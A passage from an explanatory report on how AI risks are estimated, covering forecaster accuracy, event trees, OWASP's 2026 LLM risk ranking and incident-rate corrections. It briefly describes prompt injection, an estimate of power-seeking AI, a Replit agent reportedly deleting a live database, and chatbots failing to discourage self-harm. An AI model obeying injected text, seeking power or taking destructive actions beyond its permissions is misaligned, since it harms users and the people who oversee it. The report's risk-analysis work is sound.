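| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models explain all four misses, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

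Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. But many questions favored these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

The later surveys suggest that forecasters still underestimate the pace of AI progress. In April and May 2026, LEAP members predicted the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If this measure doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's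 50% time horizon has been, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and its experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters thus moved closer to the experts, at least on how important AI will be.

### Why don't good scores settle the argument about catastrophe?

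Underestimating AI progress should lead to underestimating AI risk, but it explains only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Even with this assumption, the superforecasters' median was lower than the specialists' original 2%.

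Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so picking the best short-term forecasters wouldn't favor either side. A good score is also weak evidence of skill at estimating tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none of them happens. The chance of no disasters is 90% if the first forecaster is right and 99.9% if the second is, so the record fits both well even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

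Because the answers won't be known for a long time, the tournament rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say. People who did well at this gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. But someone can predict a group's beliefs accurately even if those beliefs are wrong. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other.

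### What distorts estimates of small probabilities?

The answer scale can affect an estimate more than the respondent's knowledge of AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the specialists. The researchers then showed the same people the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

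When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only "very unlikely" both times, so it isn't clear which answer is closer to what they believe. At the time of the interview, the researchers had not tried this on superforecasters or specialists, so nobody knew whether those groups' answers would change less.

The Delphi panel's scale may have pushed its estimates of catastrophe upward. People who divide probability among categories, as the panelists did with five levels of harm, tend toward an even split, a bias psychologists call *partition dependence*. An even split would give catastrophe 20%, and the panel's highest estimate was 21.5%. That could be a coincidence, and the panel did give different estimates for different risks. But a scale with three mild levels and no separate level for catastrophe might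 well have produced lower estimates.

People can judge a vivid scenario more likely than a vague one even when that is logically impossible. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, but adding a condition can never make an event more probable. Saeri and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their study, since catastrophic thresholds may be easier to picture for weapons than for slow economic change. If so, weapons would rank too high.

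Self-selection can also produce very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. The median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, but the two surveys also differed in question wording and answer format and were more than two years apart, so the gap can't be attributed to self-selection alone.

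Researchers can also make mistakes when they report experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented forecasts of the share of panelists who would choose an outcome as the probability of that outcome. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to choose an outcome may think the outcome itself is more or less likely than 30%. The institute later corrected the error.

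With most predictions, feedback would eventually expose errors like these, but for catastrophes there is none.

### Splitting a disaster into steps

Instead of asking for the probability of a whole disaster, researchers can draw an *event tree*. It starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where a safeguard could work or fail. Experts estimate each branch separately, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of ending up there. Here is an invented path to a long blackout:

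| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to get into a power grid's control system this year | 10% |
| The backup controls fail | 5% |
| The power stays off for more than a week | 20% |

The overall probability is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year. The steps are easier to judge than the overall probability, and some can be checked against data. Two engineers who disagree about the overall probability can also find the step they disagree on.

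The calculation goes wrong if an expert treats dependent steps as independent. Suppose the 5% failure rate for the backup comes from tests of ordinary breakdowns. Attackers who got past the main defenses are probably skilled, and may have sabotaged the backup too. If the backup then fails half the time, and the damage makes a long outage 40% likely, the overall probability is 2% a year, 20 times the original estimate.

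A different error occurs when experts leave out a path they haven't thought of, which always makes the total too low. For example, a faulty software update might cause the same blackout with no attacker involved. If that has a 0.4% chance per year, the real total is about 0.5%, five times the tree's total.

Small errors also compound when an estimate is the product of several probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and arrived at about 5%. Hadshar lists his first four estimates: a 65% chance that it would be feasible to build the relevant AI systems, 80% that there would be strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% that some would then seek power in ways that did roughly $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying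 these gives about a 14% chance of that much damage, not of an existential catastrophe. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known early test of event trees is the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. It examined two power plants in detail. For each way an accident could start, such as a broken pipe, the team asked whether the electricity, the emergency cooling or the containment building would fail. They calculated the failure rates of these systems from data on pumps, valves and human errors, filling gaps with judgment. They concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

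In 1978, a review panel appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supported the Reactor Safety Study's method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most, though it had not predicted this exact accident. Its ranking of causes was useful even though its estimate of the overall probability was in doubt.

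The later record doesn't show whether that probability was right. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had major meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one accident per 4,800 reactor-years. That is about four times the study's rate, but Chernobyl had a very different design from the plants in the study. Three Mile Island is the only such accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years of American operation. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one by now would be about one in five, so a single accident is only mild evidence that the estimate was too low.

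Fukushima shows more clearly how risk estimates can go wrong when failures are dependent. One tsunami knocked out backup generators at several reactors, and three cores melted. Multiplying the generators' ordinary failure rates would have made losing so many at once look almost impossible.

### Event trees for AI-assisted cyberattacks

AI researchers have started to build similar models with less data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on experts because many of the risks are unprecedented. It notes that nuclear regulators also use expert estimates.

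*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) may be the most detailed attempt so far. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Each model estimates yearly damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The models break down the chance of success by step, such as getting into the network and stealing passwords.

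Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in risk. In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI increased all four factors by half, the total would rise to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage attackers would cause without useful AI, mostly from historical data. They then asked how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates for more of the risk models.

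The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement also grew as the AI became more capable. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often lower quantities, and they were less uncertain, especially about highly capable AI. This combination is worrying for estimates of extreme losses, but the comparison doesn't show which set of estimates is right.

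In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. This result is weaker than it sounds because Murray and colleagues included only attacks for which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They also favored attacks that had been common in the past, which makes the models easier to fill in but leaves out the unprecedented attacks that matter most for estimating catastrophes.

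The models also simplify the attacks. Each step either succeeds or fails completely, and an attack succeeds only if every step does, so the models can't represent a thief who steals half the files. The hacking tests don't measure persuasion, although several of the attacks depend on deceiving people. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope publishing the numbers will help experts pinpoint where they disagree, which seems the better use for now.

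### What if the argument itself is wrong?

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for very small probabilities. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

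Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. Multiplying those two chances shows that the possible flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

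The chance that a risk estimate is flawed can make a ranking of rare disasters almost meaningless. Suppose a second report puts a different catastrophe at one in 10 million, with the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one. Based on the reported estimates, the second catastrophe is 100 times as likely as the first. After allowing for mistakes, it is only about 10% more likely (1.1 in a million against 1.001 in a million).

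Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The corrected figure still depends on a guess about the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is much harder to estimate. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the second term would shrink to one in a billion.

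The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their understanding of AI is badly wrong, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is, the total rises to about 11 in a million. Some of them may have already allowed for this. But they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result it achieved in 2025, so a 1% chance that they are badly wrong doesn't seem excessive.

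The correction matters much less for high estimates. A 1% chance that the argument is flawed would change the Delphi panel's 21.5% estimate by less than one percentage point. The panel has larger and more ordinary problems, such as who answered and what they thought "catastrophe" meant.

A second argument can reduce the risk of a mistake if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two panels of AI experts who have read the same papers and worry about the same scenarios would offer much less protection.

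## What happened when security rankings combined votes with incident data?

A better check on expert judgment is a source with different weaknesses, such as test results or incident records. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, has combined practitioners' votes with data in two influential rankings. Its list for websites takes most of its entries from test results and two from a survey of practitioners. Its August 2026 list for applications built on large language models reportedly gives votes three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents one-quarter. An attack called prompt injection ranked first on that list, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

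OWASP's lists have no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline. A risk's place on a list can therefore affect what companies spend money on.

### Eight places for data, two for votes

For OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), security companies and other contributors supplied test results for more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP calculated the share of tested applications that had each type of weakness at least once. It counted an application with 4,000 instances of a flaw the same as one with four, because automated tools report every instance while human testers tend to report a repeated flaw once.

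These data include the applications that passed, so they avoid the biggest gap in AI incident records. They also measure weaknesses rather than attacks, so a flaw counts even if no attacker ever finds it.

OWASP's ranking depends on more than how common a weakness is. Security misconfiguration ranks second and cryptographic failures rank fourth, even though cryptographic failures affect more applications on average (3.80% compared with 3.00%). OWASP also used average scores for how easily attackers can exploit each type of weakness and how much technical damage they could do. It took these scores from about 175,000 records of published flaws.

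OWASP ranked 12 categories with these data but used the data to fill only eight of the ten places. It chose the other two from a survey of practitioners. OWASP's reason is that examining test data is "essentially looking into the past". After a new kind of weakness is discovered, it can take years before tools can test for it in many applications, and tools may never detect some weaknesses reliably.

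Logging failures rank ninth and are on the list because of the survey. An application has this weakness if it doesn't record suspicious activity or doesn't alert anyone to it. OWASP expects the data to always understate this category, probably because testing an application from outside can't show whether anyone at the company got an alert. Supply chain failures, such as a compromised component from another developer, rank third. They have the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for ease of attack and damage, and survey respondents overwhelmingly chose them as a top concern.

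In both cases, OWASP has a testable reason for distrusting a low count. For example, testers could ask a sample of companies for access to their alert systems and see whether they find the logging failures missing from the data.

### How did OWASP rank language model risks in 2026?

The language model list began in 2023, and according to Respan, every edition before 2026 ranked risks by community vote alone. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to influence the ranking. The announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which maintains the list, mentions "thousands of real-world incidents" but gives no weights. The 75% and 25% weights come from descriptions of the document by ReversingLabs and other companies.

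The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found 6,639 (86%) with enough detail to sort by type of risk. If vague records are more common for some risks than others, leaving out the remaining 1,075 will have affected the counts.

Many of the records probably describe flaws that have not hurt anybody, because vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone exploits them. If the harm database was the AI Incident Database, which has about 1,800 incidents, roughly three-quarters or more of the records must have come from the vulnerability databases. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, probably gives the incident data too much credit in saying that they show what has caused real-world harm.

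Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists every change in rank. The last column shows how votes and incidents compared, where accounts of the list describe it:

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Votes and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First by vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agree |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agree |
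| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | – |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | – |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | – |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom by vote, near the top by incidents |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | – |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | – |

*Excessive agency* means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires, as when an assistant that only needs to read email can also send it. *Unbounded consumption* means that users or attackers can run up huge computing costs.

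The incident data probably changed the list less than the publicity suggests. Excessive agency rose three places, but when votes and incidents agree about a risk, adding the incidents hardly moves it. Most of its rise must therefore come from a change in the votes since the previous edition, as companies gave AI agents more tools and permissions. Unbounded consumption rose four places, which Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes to the vote. Misinformation, which rose two places, is the only risk that clearly rose because of incidents.

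A risk can also fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the category. Patel says it fell because everything above it became more urgent.

### How could prompt injection stay first?

*Prompt injection* is input that changes a model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend. An attacker might type it into a chatbot or hide it in a document the model will read. It is hard to prevent because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, with no reliable way to mark which is which.

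Even with three-quarters of the weight on votes, it is surprising that injection stayed first. To miss the top ten by incidents, it must have ranked 11th or lower among a longer list of candidates. Suppose OWASP had averaged each risk's two ranks, using its 75% and 25% weights. Injection's average would have been at best

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

A risk that ranked second in both votes and incidents would average 2. Sensitive information disclosure is second on the list, and votes and incidents agree on it, so it would probably have overtaken the top-ranked risk.

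OWASP therefore probably averaged the scores, and injection was probably far ahead in the vote. If disclosure scored 9 out of 10 on incidents and injection scored 1, injection would need to lead the vote by at least 2.7 points to stay first.

A 25% weight means little without the scores it applies to. Suppose the vote scores range from 2 to 10 but the incident scores only range from 4 to 6. The vote can then change a risk's combined score by up to six points (0.75 × 8), while incidents can change it by at most half a point (0.25 × 2). Incidents would have about a thirteenth of the influence despite their 25% weight. Both sets of scores need a common scale before weighting, as with Dawes's exam scores and grades.

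### Do defenses explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this account, the voters were judging inherent risk, while the incident records reflect only the residual risk after defenses. That is a good argument for keeping injection on the list, because if a low count persuaded companies to stop paying for defenses, attacks that now fail would start to succeed.

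But the low count doesn't show that defenses caused it. The number of injections on record depends on how many people attempt them, how many attempts succeed, and how many successes somebody records as injections. Here are three invented situations that all produce the same count:

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Share recorded as injections | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
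| Strong defenses | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Few attackers | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Poor records | 1,000,000 | 20% | 200,000 | 0.005% | 10 |

A company can't tell from the ten records whether its defenses are strong or the records are poor. It should keep its defenses in the first case, but it urgently needs better ones in the second.

The same explanation could apply to any low count. Someone who thinks vector and embedding weaknesses belong at the top could say that careful engineering keeps them out of the databases. If a high count shows that a risk is serious and a low count shows that people are defending against it, no count could lower a risk's rank. OWASP was also selective, since it explained away the low count for injection but took the high count for misinformation as a sign that voters had underrated that risk.

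Wilson's comments make it unlikely that the models themselves are well defended. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, and the list's main advice is to assume that attackers will fool the model. Defenses could still work after that happens. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth gives the example of an agent that can reach only one record in a database, so a successful injection does little damage. But if most companies limited their agents like this, excessive agency would probably not have risen to third place with support from both the votes and the incident data.

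**Labeling may explain part of the low count.** *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in the OWASP document that divides the ten risks into entry points, amplifiers and impacts. Excessive agency is mainly an amplifier, because it can let an injection cause a dangerous action instead of just a strange answer. Suppose 100 attacks start with an injection, and 60 of them end in leaked data and 40 in an agent doing damage. Classifying them by cause gives 100 injections, while classifying them by effect gives 60 cases of disclosure, 40 of excessive agency and no injections.

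OWASP's own analysts sometimes put one incident under several risks. According to Claw Times, the analysts' review of early 2026 covers an attack on Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. The analysts filed it under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure, and tool misuse, which comes from OWASP's separate list for AI agents. A classifier limited to one label could reasonably have assigned any of the three.

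### What evidence would test the defense explanation?

The number of attempted injections would be the most direct evidence. Companies that screen messages to their chatbots know how many suspected injections they block, and could publish the number per million messages. Some of the blocked messages would be harmless, but a high number of confirmed attempts would rule out a shortage of attackers.

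Testers could also run the same attacks on the same application with its defenses on and then off. If the defenses cut the attack success rate from 20% to 0.1%, OWASP's explanation would become much more plausible, but a cut from 20% to 15% wouldn't have that effect. The tests would have to include applications from ordinary companies as well as from companies with large security teams, whose results might not be typical.

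Researchers could also test whether defenses keep the count low by checking whether organizations without them suffer more injections per million messages than similar organizations that have them. But organizations that attract more attacks may buy more protection, and those with weak defenses may keep poor logs and notice fewer attacks. Either would make defenses look less effective than they are.

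Checking the labels would probably take the least work. OWASP could reread a few hundred of the records it filed under disclosure and excessive agency and count how many began with an injection. If a large share did, the incident ranking understates injection, whether or not the defenses work.

### Why did voters rank misinformation so low?

Misinformation had the widest gap between votes and incidents. OWASP's category covers false or unsupported output that seems credible enough to influence a person, a program or another AI agent.

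Mend.io suggests that voters think mainly about attackers, while a model can spread misinformation without one. This is plausible for a community of security practitioners, many of whom presumably stop attacks for a living. Constantin (2026) makes a related point in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, advising readers to keep in mind that Wilson is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam.

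Invicti thinks voters have an outdated picture of the risk, in which a chatbot misleads a user and nothing else happens. In its example, a coding assistant reports a serious vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The example shows how a false statement can now trigger work or actions in other systems. But three wasted hours are a small loss, so it also shows why a common problem can deserve a low rank.

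Mend.io goes further and claims the incident record shows that the most expensive failures have no attacker. A count of incidents can't support this because it doesn't measure cost. Misinformation may also be unusually easy to record. For example, when a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented, the evidence is in a public filing. Voters may therefore have been right that other risks do more damage, even if they were wrong about how often misinformation causes trouble.

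### How much does the choice of weights matter?

Suppose a list has two risks, each scored out of ten by vote and by incidents. Item X, somewhat like prompt injection, gets 10 by vote and 0 by incidents. Item Y gets 6 by vote and 9 by incidents.

| Weight on votes | Weight on incidents | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 7.5 | 6.75 | X |
| 69% | 31% | 6.9 | 6.9 | Tie |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 7.5 | Y |

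To find the tie, let w be the weight on votes and set the two totals equal:

10w = 6w + 9(1 − w)

13w = 9

w ≈ 0.69

X ranks above Y only when votes get more than about 69% of the weight. Lowering that weight from 75% to 65% would reverse their order without any new information about either risk.

According to ReversingLabs, the project leads chose 75% because they thought one noisy year of incident data shouldn't override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The larger concern is probably that the databases miss some kinds of event or file them under the wrong risk, and collecting more years of data in the same way wouldn't fix that. Random noise probably matters less. If a risk accounts for 10% of 6,639 independent records, chance alone gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point, although copies and clusters of similar flaws would widen it.

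Correcting the data can matter as much as choosing the weights. If a review of labels and defenses corrected X's incident score from 0 to 4, X would lead at any vote weight above 56%, so people who disagreed about the weights would be more likely to agree on the ranking.

The 75/25 rule also limits how far incidents can raise a risk. A risk that scores 2 by vote and 10 by incidents gets a total of 4, less than a risk that scores 5 on both. Misinformation therefore couldn't rank near the top while voters placed it near the bottom, even with a perfect incident score. The web list fills eight places from data and two from a survey. Under that rule, misinformation would probably rank much higher, and prompt injection would need one of the two survey places.

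The web list relies on its data for most categories and uses votes to correct a couple of known gaps. The language model list gives every incident count the same 25% weight, even though some counts are surely more complete than others. Bayesian methods can weight each count by how informative it is.

Unlike exploit prediction scores, neither list includes a prediction that later events could prove wrong. Researchers could test different weights for votes and incident data by checking which best predict next year's records, but the test would favor incident data if those records came from the same databases. Insurance losses or the results of independent audits would be fairer outcomes to predict.

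### Votes and incidents are not independent

Practitioners already know about famous incidents when they vote. A voter who had read about the Replit agent that reportedly deleted a live database would have had good reason to rank excessive agency highly, and the same event may also have been counted in the incident data. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk where expert judgment and the record "agree most clearly" and says companies can see from this where to start. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the voters had not known about the incidents.

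This double counting can give incidents more weight than OWASP intended. Suppose 30% of a typical vote reflects incidents the voter has heard of, and 70% reflects other knowledge. Incidents would then have a total weight of

0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.475

or almost half. The two sets of incidents aren't the same, however. Voters mostly remember the dramatic ones, while the databases also contain thousands that never made the news.

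Expert opinion also affects the incident data, because security researchers look for the flaws that their community considers important and report what they find. That should raise the count for prompt injection, which has topped the list in every edition. Its low count is therefore less likely to reflect a lack of interest and more likely to result from mislabeled records or the database's entry rules. A vulnerability database mostly lists flaws in particular products, so it may have no suitable entry for a weakness that nearly all language models share.

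OWASP could reduce the overlap by asking voters which incidents influenced each rating and what else they considered. A high rating would add very little if it were based on the Replit story, but it would add information the databases lack if it were based on unpublished attacks or private test results.

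## How can counts be corrected and combined with expert estimates?

An incident count becomes more useful once researchers divide it by how much people use the AI system and adjust for unrecorded incidents. Bayesian statistics can then combine it with experts' estimates, giving the count less weight where reporting is poor. The main obstacle is missing data. Companies keep most usage figures private, and nobody knows what share of AI incidents reach the databases. Letting experts adjust the final result by hand has mostly made predictions worse in the few settings where researchers have tested it.

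### From counts to rates

A rising count can mean more reporting, more use, or more harm per use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates the last two by comparing the growth of harm with the growth of exposure. US regulators recorded 537 relevant incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, about 1.9 times as many. Over the same period, the miles these vehicles drove rose about 3.3-fold, from 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4 incidents per million miles.

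The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork because nobody had published a total. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's mileage using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The rate fell in 2025 under either estimate, to about 4.4 using only the first and about 7.5 using only the second.

Their other main example shows how little of a harm an incident database can capture. They used usage data to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users raised the subject. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but they estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which chatbots responded this way fell from 60% to about a third.

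Most of this estimate depends on figures that OpenAI chose to publish. The company said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and reported how often its models gave undesirable answers. The rate of undesirable answers comes from especially challenging conversations, so the estimated totals are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots were similar, because Google, for example, had released no comparable data by May 2026. Allowing for rough errors in their inputs, they give a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew, and a 10% chance that both rose. They leave the rest unclassified.

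### Who has the usage data?

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that exposure is hard to measure almost everywhere outside driverless cars:

| Use of AI | Possible measure of exposure | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Miles driven | Companies and regulators, partly public |
| Chatbots | Conversations on a given subject | Companies, which publish a few figures |
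| Hiring | Applications that AI helped to screen | Employers and software vendors, who don't have to report them |
| Medicine | Decisions that AI informed | Mostly nobody, because few patient records flag them |
| Deepfake scams | Attempts, or people targeted | Nobody |

Knowing that a technology is common isn't enough to establish how often it affects decisions. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but the number of hiring decisions that AI influences is unknown.

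AI companies could publish much more data. Sidhu and colleagues describe screening messages with automated filters and reviewing stored logs for problems the filters missed. A company that does this could report the number of flagged conversations per million without revealing what any user wrote. For scams and cyberattacks, these counts still wouldn't be enough, because criminals don't report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to say whether deepfake investment scams were becoming more or less harmful per attempt.

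Researchers must also choose a unit of exposure, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 100,000 predictions in a year, doctors use 5,000 of them in treating 1,000 patients, and ten patients come to harm. The rate is 1 in 10,000 per prediction, 1 in 500 per decision and 1 in 100 per patient. Any of these could be reasonable, but comparing the rate per prediction with a hiring system's rate per job applicant would make medical AI look very safe. Aviation has a similar problem with runway incursions, in which a plane, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) warns that ignoring differences in how airports count traffic, including training flights, can move an airport several places in a ranking.

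*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating exposure as part of the question instead of as a later correction. A regulator choosing which product to restrict may want harm per use, while one deciding where to spend a budget probably wants total harm.

Dividing incident counts by exposure does not correct for missing reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays barely improved it. A rate based on the database's counts would have looked precise but had little relation to the real rate.

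The same study suggests that experts can learn more from the database by reading the incidents in context. Using the reports alone, its authors identified the robotaxi company Cruise's expansion in California in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as major changes in risk. But they also had the state's data, so this wasn't a blind test.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many events are on neither. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

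Suppose list A has 300 AI incidents, list B has 200, and 60 are on both. List A contains 60 of the 200 incidents on list B, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there must be 1,000 in total:

Total ≈ (size of A × size of B) / number on both

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The lists contain 440 different incidents between them, so about 560 are on neither. (A common correction for small samples changes the total to 991.)

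This method works only if an incident on list A is no more likely than any other to be on list B. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) identifies dependence between lists as the best-known way the method fails. AI incident databases almost certainly have this problem because, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes, they all consist of incidents reported in the news.

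To see the effect, suppose 1,000 incidents really happen but the press covers only 400. Database A picks up 300 of those and database B picks up 200, each choosing independently from the covered incidents. A has three-quarters of the covered incidents, so it should have about three-quarters of B's 200, or 150. The formula then gives

300 × 200 / 150 = 400

That is the number of incidents the press covered. The other 600 had no chance of being in either database, so they can't affect the overlap. The estimate comes out too low because the databases share too many incidents. It can also come out too high, for instance if two databases cover different languages and so rarely list the same incident.

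Researchers can't tell from the lists how large this error is. Theodoro explains that any estimate needs an assumption about dependence that they can't test with the data. With three lists, researchers can model the dependence between each pair, but they still have to make an assumption about the dependence among all three.

**Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents.** *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) did much of the groundwork by merging the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. The merged set has 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from the first two databases and 6,129 from the OECD alone. Somebody could use the overlaps in the merged records to make such an estimate, but it would at best show how many incidents the press had covered.

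Matching errors would add to the uncertainty. If researchers failed to match 20 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the OECD's monitor can split one incident into several when related articles appear more than four days apart, which makes such errors likely.

A better second list would come from a source other than the news. For AI scams, researchers could compare bank records with a survey of victims. Company disclosures are less promising. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to US securities filings and found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them.

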